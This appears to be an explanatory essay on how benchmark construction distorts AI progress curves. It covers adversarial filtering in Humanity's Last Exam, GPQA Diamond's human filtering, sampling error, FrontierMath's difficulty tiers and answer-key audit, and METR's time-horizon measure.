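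Because LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, two scores from different years can refer to different problems, and part of a rise may only reflect easier contests. However, building such a benchmark does not require looking at a model's answers, so the method does not lower the first scores.

### Keeping only problems that current models fail

Suppose a benchmark's makers have 1,000 candidate problems. A model has a 0.2 chance of solving each of 500 problems and a 0.6 chance of solving each of the rest, so its expected score is 40%. The makers run the model once on every candidate and keep the problems it fails. About 400 of the harder problems and 200 of the easier ones remain, and the model's recorded score on these 600 is 0%.

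If the makers run the same model again, it solves about 80 of the 400 harder problems and 120 of the 200 easier ones, or 33% of all 600. A score curve that began with the filtering run would rise by 33 points without any change in the model, because some of the original failures were bad luck.

If the model's chances of success on the candidates have mean m and variance v, its expected score on the second run is

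m − v/(1 − m).

In the example, m is 0.4 and v is 0.04, which gives 0.33. The filter made the benchmark only about 7 points harder for this model, and luck accounts for the rest of the fall from 40% to 0%. If all the candidates were equally hard, v would be zero and the filter would not make the benchmark any harder. If the model always solved some problems and always failed the others, v would be m(1 − m), and the score would stay at 0% on every later run.

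Requiring more failures lowers the model's score slowly. If the makers keep only the problems that the model fails three times in a row, about 288 remain, and the model still scores 24% on the next run. Requiring even more failures can't bring the score below 20%, because the model has a 20% chance of solving the hardest candidates.

HellaSwag ran into this kind of limit in practice. It tests common sense by having a model pick the most plausible ending for a short description, and it filtered the wrong endings rather than the questions. It was meant to fix an earlier benchmark, *SWAG* (2018), which started with 1,023 machine-written wrong endings for each example and filtered them down to 9. The language model BERT then learned to spot the wrong endings anyway.

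*HellaSwag* (2019) used BERT itself as the model the filter tried to fool. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on endings from SWAG's weak text generator, however long the filtering went on. It fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a better generator, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four endings. The generator mattered because a filter can only pick the hardest of the candidates it gets. The drop below 30% held over many random splits of the data.

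Filtering also bunches the remaining problems just above the level of the best current model. Suppose a model solves every problem up to its own level and none above it, and each level of difficulty has half as many candidate problems as the level below, because harder problems take more effort to write. The makers discard every problem the best current model can solve. Half of the surviving problems are one level above that model, a quarter are two levels above and an eighth are three levels above. If capability rises by one level a year, the best score goes from 0% to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 94%. Steady progress looks like a breakthrough followed by a long slowdown, and the same curve would appear whichever year the makers ran the filter.

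### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark with this kind of filter is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred academic subjects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Mathematics makes up 41% of it. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts competing for a $500,000 prize pool wrote the questions, and a program tried each one on leading models before the expert could submit it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A free-form question could be submitted only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

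The program logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final 2,500.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The University of Sydney (2026) says the low scores "were the point". Phan and colleagues attribute them partly to the benchmark's design and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

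Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the *Nature* paper, which was accepted in November 2025. On 29 January, Jeon Hye-jin (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo* that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38.3%, based on results from the Center for AI Safety. Two weeks later, Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record with 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 56.8%, or 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of its model card.

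The later results are close to that. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, leads Artificial Analysis' table with 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. The highest score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, whose latest notice dates from September 2026, is 54.8%. The last three points come from different evaluators, one of which left out 342 questions, so a flat curve through them may not mean that progress stopped in April.

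The luck effect in the worked example explains very little of this rise, because the launch scores come from fresh runs on the finished benchmark, not from the filtering runs. Models that had failed nearly every problem during filtering rose to between 2.7% and 8.0% in the fresh runs, and the published curve starts after that increase.

The filter may still have lowered the launch scores in another way. It selected questions that those particular models get wrong, so an equally capable model with different weaknesses should do better. The multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of HLE and have at least five options each, give some evidence of this. Random guessing on them would score up to 4.8% on the whole benchmark, and three of the four models in the filter scored less than that. Their wrong answers were probably not random, since the filter favours questions with a tempting wrong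 option.

Results for models outside the filter suggest that the handicap was small. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. The largest gap that might reflect a handicap is between o3-mini, which scored 13.4%, and o1, which scored 5.4 points lower. But o3-mini answered only the questions without images, and it may have been a better model. Even if the filter caused the whole gap, the handicap could explain perhaps 5 of the first 17 points gained after o1, because GPT-5 scored another 12 points above o3-mini. It could explain hardly any of the further 30 points gained in the following year, because GPT-5 and the models that followed were all outside the filter.

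The questions have been public since 2025, so some of the rise could come from developers training on them, deliberately or not, rather than from filtering or progress. The makers keep a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale Labs does not publish scores on it.

So the models did get much better at answering HLE's questions, apart from any gain due to leaked answers. It is harder to say how fast their capability grew, because the filter removed most of the questions o1 could solve, and nobody has shown how difficulty is distributed among the remaining questions above o1's level. If there are fewer questions at each harder level, as in the example where the number halves, the scores overstate the pace of improvement at first and understate it later.

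The filter also lets faulty questions through. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes, because good models' answers rarely match the key. If every faulty question passed while only 13,000 of 70,000 attempts did, the filter would make faults about five times as common. For example, a fault rate of 2% among the submissions would become almost 11%. Human reviewers then had to find the faults, but they did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

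The *Nature* paper estimates that experts dispute 15.4% of the final answers. If the key were wrong in all those cases, a perfect model would score about 85%. As with MMLU, this uncertainty about the maximum score matters more as scores rise. Zhai, Wang and colleagues have since produced a revised version of the questions, described in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

### Keeping problems that non-experts fail

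GPQA Diamond selects its questions by testing people instead of models. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two other specialists then answered each question, as did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

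The makers discarded 250 questions, some because outsiders could work out the answer and some because a specialist missed it. Removing the questions that specialists missed eliminates many faulty ones, which a filter against models would keep, but also sound ones that are too hard for a typical specialist. The remaining questions are too hard for a clever outsider to work out in half an hour but easy enough for a specialist to answer.

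Because no model was used to select GPQA's questions, GPT-4 started at 39%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with remarkable staying power before it became saturated. Scores would have risen much faster if the questions, which fall in a narrow range of difficulty for people, had also been about equally hard for models. Their difficulty probably varied more for models than for people. Someone outside the field may fail a question only because they have never read the right textbook, while a model has been trained on nearly all of them and fails for other reasons.

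Choosing questions by how people answered them distorts the human scores. Artificial Analysis quotes the 65% and 34% as results for GPQA Diamond, but they belong to the full set. On the Diamond questions, the two specialists scored 100% by construction. A new specialist would score less, for the same reason that the model in the filtering example scored more on its second run. Suppose specialists have a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half of the original questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half, which averages 65%. Two specialists would both be right on about 48% of the questions, and a new specialist would score about 82% on those. The date when models overtook specialists on GPQA Diamond therefore depends on whether the specialists' score is taken to be 65%, 82% or 100%.

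### Sampling from a defined population of work

A maker can also define a population of tasks, such as the work accountants do in a year, and sample from it without regard to whether models can do the tasks. GDPval, which covers real tasks from 44 occupations, comes close to this. The makers still have to leave out tasks they cannot turn into a test, such as those that depend on months of dealing with the same client, but they do not discard any for being too easy.

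Problems sampled from an occupation cluster at the same levels of difficulty as the occupation's tasks. Suppose 70 of every 100 tasks are routine and about equally hard. The score will jump by about 70 points when models pass that level, even if their capability rose only a little, as on any benchmark with bunched problems. But unlike a jump on HLE, this jump means that most of the occupation's tasks have come within reach. Its exact meaning depends on whether the makers sample by hours or by number of tasks, because sampling by hours gives long tasks more weight.

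Random sampling brings an error that statisticians can calculate. If a model would solve a share p of the whole population, its score on n independently drawn problems has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Many benchmarks are small enough for this to matter. The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes 40 problems from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. For a model that would solve half of all such problems, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points, so its score could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Halving the standard error would take 160 problems. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, which makes the score on those 40 problems more consistent but does not show how the model would do on others.

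When two models answer the same 40 problems, the error in the gap between their scores is usually smaller than the formula gives, because an easy draw raises both scores. Clusters of similar problems make the error larger. The formula also doesn't account for biased selection. With a million candidate problems instead of 1,000, the filtered benchmark in the earlier example would have almost no sampling error, but the unchanged model's score would still rise from 0% to 33%.

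### Selection across the whole field

Even benchmark makers who don't filter problems want a benchmark that separates current models. Few developers will report results if every model scores 2% or every model scores 98%. Most problems therefore end up slightly harder than what the best models could solve when the benchmark was made. Phan and colleagues built HLE because models had passed 90% on MMLU.

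The replacement soon comes under the same pressure. Artificial Analysis now lists HLE as a legacy benchmark, along with GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions. The 40 CritPt problems are themselves a hard subset of 70. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of HLE, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If such an update replaced 250 questions a model solves with 250 it fails, the model's score on HLE's 2,500 questions would fall from 55% to 45%. A chart that mixed the two editions would show a decline even though the model had not changed.

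This cycle makes benchmark curves look similar. They start low, because the makers chose problems that were too hard for current models, then climb and flatten, and the next benchmark starts the cycle again. Phan and colleagues noted how quickly models had gone from near zero to near perfect on earlier benchmarks, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. Six weeks after that date, the best score was 48.4%, close to the forecast score.

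How fast scores rise depends on how far beyond current models' capability the benchmark's problems extend. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year and a benchmark has 100 all-or-nothing problems spread evenly over the next two units. Models will saturate it in two years. If the next benchmark's 100 problems are spread over only one unit, models will saturate it in one year, even though progress has not sped up. Faster saturation of newer benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, unless someone checks that they cover as wide a range of capability as the older ones.

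Makers can reasonably reply that a useful benchmark has to be sensitive at the models' current level of capability. Item response theory supports them. The information a problem gives about a model's capability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the problem's discrimination and P is the model's chance of solving it, so it is greatest when P is one half. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information, so makers would need about five times as many such problems to measure the model equally well. Epoch AI likewise argues that new benchmarks have to find where models still struggle.

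*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, instead uses 544 prompts that people find easy and would be surprised to see a leading model fail. A prompt could be included even if every model got it right, and the five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. Leading models scored in the fifties on HLE that year, so the height of a curve depends heavily on which kind of problem the makers were looking for.

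To separate the models again, Kelly and colleagues kept the prompts but changed the scoring rule. They grouped the prompts into families of four and credited a family only if the model succeeded consistently. The top five models then ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Multiplying probabilities explains most of the wider spread. If successes are independent, a model that succeeds on 96% of prompts will succeed on all four in a family 85% of the time, and a model that succeeds on 98% will do so 92% of the time.

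The makers' reply is right about comparing models released at about the same time, but it does not extend to the shape of a curve over several years. A fever thermometer covers only a few degrees, but those degrees are the same size as on any other thermometer. Benchmarks have no such shared unit, so a series of them can track progress only if enough of the same models have been tested on neighbouring benchmarks to link their scales, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

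## Difficulty tiers, with FrontierMath as the worked case

Benchmark makers can cover a wider range of capability by writing some problems that current models should solve and others that should stay out of reach for longer. They usually sort these into difficulty tiers, which are groups of problems they judge to be similarly hard. When they combine the tiers into one percentage, the result depends on how many problems each tier contains.

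### How makers assign tiers

The best-known example is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

The essay *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* summarises an online thread in which Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, described how its staff rate each FrontierMath problem for background, creativity and execution. Background is the knowledge a solver needs, from advanced high-school mathematics to topics that most graduate students have never learned. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours it would then take to compute the answer.

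Other benchmark makers sort problems by a single criterion. The 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI selected in 2024, are grouped by how long developers think a fix would take. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the expertise a person would need, from technical non-expert to expert.

All of these labels describe difficulty for people. FrontierMath's tiers also combine three ratings into one ranking. A problem that needs an obscure theorem and an hour of thought might share a tier with one that needs only school mathematics and ten hours. The first problem would probably be much easier for a model trained on most of the mathematical literature.

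### How pooling gives each tier a weight

Suppose tier k contains nₖ of a benchmark's N problems, and a model solves a share sₖ of them. The pooled score is

S = Σ (nₖ/N)sₖ.

Each tier's weight in the pooled score is its share of the problems. If half the problems are in Tier 2 and a quarter are in Tier 3, a 10-point gain in Tier 2 raises the pooled score by 5 points, while the same gain in Tier 3 raises it by 2.5.

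The table gives invented results for the best model in each of five years, and the pooled scores for three mixes of problems. The three numbers in each heading are the percentages of problems in Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

| Year | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Pooled, 60/30/10 | Pooled, 25/50/25 | Pooled, 10/20/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 70 | 15 | 5 | 47 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
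| 3 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 26 |
| 4 | 95 | 85 | 40 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 95 | 85 | 97 | 93.8 | 88.5 |

With mostly easy problems, the yearly gains shrink from 33.5 points to 10.5, so progress appears to slow throughout. With mostly hard problems, they grow from 10.5 points to 34, so it appears to speed up throughout. With the middle mix, progress appears to speed up and then slow. The best model passes 50% about 1.7 years earlier on the easy mix than on the hard one.

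If every tier had the same weight, the overall score would still depend on how many tiers the benchmark's makers chose to create. If they split Tier 1 into two tiers, its problems would get half the total weight instead of a third. The weights need a reason from outside the benchmark, such as how often each kind of problem comes up in some job.

A pooled score can stay flat while scores on the easy and hard questions within it change. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Tung-Yu Wu and Pei-Yu Lo studied benchmarks on which scores barely move as models get larger and then suddenly climb. They grouped the questions by how well models did on them and found that, as models got larger, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily.

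Suppose a benchmark is half easy questions and half hard ones. Four successively larger models score 40%, 50%, 40% and 60% on the easy half, and 30%, 20%, 30% and 50% on the hard half. Their pooled scores are 35%, 35%, 35% and 55%, which looks like no progress across three models and then a breakthrough. In Wu and Lo's data, the overall score began to climb at roughly the scale where scores on the easy questions started rising again.

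Wu and Lo ordered models by scale rather than release date, and grouped problems by models' results rather than human judgement. On FrontierMath, declines in one tier are also unlikely to cancel out gains in another, because early models scored close to zero and had almost no room to get worse. A combined score can still hide differences between tiers, because models can improve at different times in each.

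### What o3's 25% meant

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 25.2%. Matolcsi (2025) writes in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that Glazer was shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students.

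Epoch AI explained that roughly 25% of the problems were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 25% in Tier 3. Tier 1 is about as hard as an olympiad or a demanding undergraduate course, although its problems can require more advanced tools. A model could score about 25% by solving all of Tier 1 and nothing else, or by solving a quarter of every tier, so the same score can reflect very different mathematical abilities.

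Glazer gave some information about which was closer to the truth. Of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve by then, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Adjusted for the size of each tier, models had solved Tier 1 problems about four times as often as Tier 3 problems. If o3's successes followed the same split, it solved about 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3.

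With those per-tier results, o3's pooled score would have been about 33% on the easy mix in the table and 16% on the hard mix. Both scores would have been equally accurate summaries of what o3 could do.

Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many of the Tier 2 ones, came from heuristic shortcuts rather than real mathematical understanding. A shortcut makes a problem easier than its tier suggests. It may work on one Tier 3 problem but not the next, so the tier's average is a poor predictor of how a model would do on another set of research problems.

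### The two scores for o3-mini

A few weeks later, OpenAI reported that its smaller model o3-mini, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including more than 28% of Tier 3. OpenAI called these numbers provisional. Given the 25/50/25 mix of tiers, o3-mini would have solved about 33% of Tiers 1 and 2 combined, only 5 points more than it solved of Tier 3, so a problem's tier seemed to have little effect on whether the model solved it.

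In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini scored 11%. Epoch AI also found that o3-mini with medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. So the tiers seemed about equally hard for the same family of models in one company's test, but clearly different in difficulty in another's.

OpenAI used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI listed this difference as a possible reason for the gap, along with more computing time and better supporting software on OpenAI's side.

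The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 solved. Suppose Epoch AI kept all 180 in the full set of 300, and the ten problems it later made public were all among the 58. Even if o3-mini failed every new problem, it would still have solved 48 of the remaining 290, or about 17%. Epoch AI measured 11%, so at least 6 points of the gap came from how the two companies ran the model.

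In the comments on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said that Epoch AI was fairly sure nobody could get the higher performance out of the public version of o3-mini. He had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, which was extremely long. The model often caught its mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported a similar gap between the claimed and measured scores for o3 after its release.

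Extra reasoning time might also explain why the tiers looked flatter in OpenAI's test, if it helps most on problems with long calculations. But if a quarter of the 180 problems were in Tier 3, that tier had only 45 problems, and sampling error alone could account for a 5-point difference between the tiers. The o3-mini sample is too small to show that Tier 3 was no harder.

Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist, couldn't translate these results into a level of mathematical ability. As far as he knew, o3-mini couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem, and he thought it did somewhat worse on proof-based competition problems than he had in ninth grade. He asked what a 60% score from the next model would mean. That model might be one school grade better than o3-mini, or o3-mini might already have solved all the unexpectedly simple problems, in which case the next model would have to be far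 better to double the score.

### Why the tiers are not a ladder for models

The estimates from Glazer's split suggest that the tiers are only loosely ordered by difficulty for models, with models solving some Tier 3 problems while failing more than half of Tier 1. If the order were strict, a model would solve nearly all of Tier 1 before making much progress on Tier 2, and so on upwards.

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, suspected that many FrontierMath problems can be solved by applying advanced techniques in fairly straightforward ways. Such problems look impossible without the right knowledge but are manageable with it. A high background rating moves a problem up the tiers because few people know the relevant mathematics, but, as with GPQA's questions, the need for rare knowledge is much less of an obstacle for a model.

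FrontierMath's format adds to this. The olympiad coach Evan Chen, who writes as vEnhance, points out that olympiad problems demand insight but little specialised knowledge or calculation, because contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath also demands insight, but its makers assume that the solver can run programs and look things up. Matolcsi adds that its answers have to be numbers or other expressions that are easy to check. From selecting contest problems, he has found that creative problems with such answers are surprisingly hard to write. If he is right, some FrontierMath problems may lack the creativity that should separate the tiers.

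Models can also solve particular problems earlier than their tier would suggest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro did. In a preliminary analysis, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint, so the tier reflected the difficulty of solving the problem without it.

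Vaintrob's main example of a distorted benchmark is FrontierMath, where she says models do not progress steadily from easier to harder questions. She compares Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. By her account, one solved about 40% of Tiers 1–3 and 20% of Tier 4, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. Their ranking would then depend on how the tiers are weighted. The model that did better on Tier 4 would have the higher overall score only if Tier 4 counted for more than 57% of the total.

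The 60% score for Gemini 3 Flash is probably a mistake. Epoch AI recorded Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, which matches the first model in her comparison. The record on Tiers 1–3 was only 50% even after GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out later, so Gemini 3 Flash is very unlikely to have scored 60%. Without that score, the comparison shows no reversal. The gap on Tier 4 is about nine problems against two, which may reflect a real difference but is weak evidence for one.

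Vaintrob also roughly calculated a correlation of 0.62, apparently between models' scores on Tiers 1–3 and on Tier 4. A correlation this low doesn't rule out a ladder, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and scores on a ladder would not follow one. Suppose five models score 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on the lower tiers and 0%, 0%, 0%, 2% and 20% on Tier 4. Apart from ties, the models rank in the same order on both, but the correlation is only 0.79. Random error on Tier 4, which has 48 problems, could easily lower it further.

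The best evidence that the tiers track difficulty comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Of these problems, 57% were solved in at least one run, and the share was higher in the lower tiers. So the tiers put problems in roughly the right order on average, but they overlapped too much to infer from a model's total which tiers its successes came from.

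### Tier 4, from 5% to 98%

Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, when reasoning models had begun to make progress on the other three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its 50 problems, mostly by spending several weeks on a question in their own field and condensing the result into a problem with a checkable answer. The Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote one of the problems, told Research in Poland (2025) that its solution fills 13 dense pages. He thought that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to devise an approach, and that nobody could solve all 50.

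The Tier 4 problem writers also tried their problems on leading models and refined them afterwards. The tier was therefore hard partly relative to the models of 2025, which would keep the first scores low. The same applies to other benchmarks whose makers test candidate problems against models.

The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro raised it to 13%, or six of the 48 private problems. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%.

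FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each is worth about 2 points, and a model's scores can differ widely between groups of problems within the tier. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant, so the 30-point gap may be due to chance.

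In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a corrected version 2. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

| Model | Version of FrontierMath | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% |

The weighting affects the score of the first model, Gemini 3 Pro, far more than that of the last, Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro scores about 35% when the private problems are pooled, but would score 28.5% if Tier 4 had half the total weight. Claude Fable 5 scores between 87% and 88% under any weighting.

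The similar scores show that the tiers no longer separated the best models' abilities, but earlier results still suggest that Tier 4 was harder. Scores on different tiers converge as they near saturation. The Tier 4 score is also imprecise, because version 2 has only 41 private problems in that tier. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of them, or 88%. If it had missed four more, its score would have been 78%.

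OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then announced a score of 98% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems. In September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI had once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

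The top tier of a benchmark is not the top of its subject. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models 68 Erdős problems, questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were all still open, and required proofs or disproofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other models none. If Epoch AI had called these problems Tier 5 and pooled them with Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra's 98% would have become 39%, with no change in the model. (Epoch AI also runs a separate collection of unsolved research questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems.)

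### What the correction did to the old curve

OpenAI had noticed more errors in FrontierMath than it expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, and mathematicians checked each one. They found errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the audit corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. That left 338 problems.

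Tier 4's share of the problems fell only from 14.3% to 12.7%, so the revision had little effect on the weights. It mainly changed the highest score a model could get. All the scores rose, but the order of the models stayed similar, which makes sense if a wrong answer key lowers every strong model's score by the same amount.

In version 1, for example, Epoch AI misstated one of its public sample problems, and several models gave the right answer to the question as written. A program comparing their answers with the answer to the intended question would have marked them wrong.

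The old curve therefore understated what models could do, but it's hard to say by how much. The audit found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50%, would then have solved about 87% of the sound problems, the same share that Claude Fable 5 solved in version 2. If the faults didn't affect the marking, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% score would be accurate.

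A chart that joined the two versions of FrontierMath would show the best score on Tiers 1–3 jumping from 50% to 87% within months. Part of that jump comes from the correction, which raised scores for all models, and part is progress, since Claude Fable 5 also beat the others on the same corrected problems. Comparing old and new models on version 2 alone would show how much was progress.

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) charts the version 1 scores for Tiers 1–3. If the faults had lowered every model's score by the same proportion, the chart would still show correctly when scores sped up or slowed down, but it would understate how close the models were to solving everything. Faults concentrated among the easier or harder problems would also have changed the shape of the curve.

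The errors also affected forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath was within reach. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then drew ten of the problems that no run had solved and tried each another 100 times, without success.

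From these and other runs, Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time would never get beyond 70%, however often anyone ran them. It allowed for faults in up to 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard. The audit found more than four times that many faults. Many of the problems that looked too hard may have had wrong answer keys, and running a model on them another 100 times would not show whether the problem was too hard or the key was wrong.

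Epoch AI projected at the time that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% on version 2 in June. A model might never have reached that score on version 1, however good it was at mathematics.

Other changes had already affected the old curve. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. In an earlier trial, the same increase had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. Epoch AI reran some recent models under the new limit, but some older points on the curve came from runs under the old one.

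### Plotting tiers separately

The simplest way to avoid arbitrary weights is to report each tier separately. The UK AI Security Institute does this for its cybersecurity tasks, plotting a separate line for each level of expertise. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires a person with more than ten years of experience.

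A pooled score would have weighted these two developments by the number of tasks the institute had written at each level. Separate lines show that models were improving quickly at apprentice level while only beginning to succeed at expert level. If the institute added 50 easy tasks, the expert line would not change.

Plotting each tier separately doesn't put the scores on an interval scale, because each tier still has its own uneven response curve. The tier labels also don't measure the distance between tiers, so a reader can't tell whether going from apprentice to practitioner takes more or less progress than going from practitioner to expert. Each tier has fewer tasks than the whole benchmark, which makes its line noisier than the pooled one.

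SWE-bench Verified includes the data for such a plot, but people usually quote it as a single percentage. The developers who rated its 500 tasks thought an engineer familiar with the software could fix about 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in 15 minutes to an hour. They rated only 45 tasks at more than an hour, including three at more than four hours. A model that solved every task rated under an hour and no others would score 91%.

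Suppose models improve from 60% to 95% on the tasks rated at under an hour, while staying at 10% on the longer ones. The pooled score rises from 55.5% to about 87%. If the next models go from 10% to 70% on the longer tasks, the pooled score rises by only 5 more points. On a chart, this looks like a slowdown, although models have just learned to do most of the jobs that take an engineer more than an hour.

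## Human working time as a measure of difficulty: METR's time horizon

SWE-bench Verified uses engineers' working time only to sort its tasks into groups, while METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses working time as its scale of difficulty. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

METR's Thomas Kwa explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing work that would take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean the model can work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

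Vaintrob counts time horizons among the measures with more natural units. People who have never seen METR's tasks know what an hour of work is, while a percentage score on FrontierMath means little to anyone who doesn't know which problems it contains. The time a task takes humans also strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). One likely reason is that models often have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

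A model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, even though hours form a ratio scale. Going from one hour to two also doesn't necessarily take as much progress as going from two to four.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

Since January 2026, METR has used a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It contains 66 very short tasks from SWAA, 157 software tasks from HCAST, and five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

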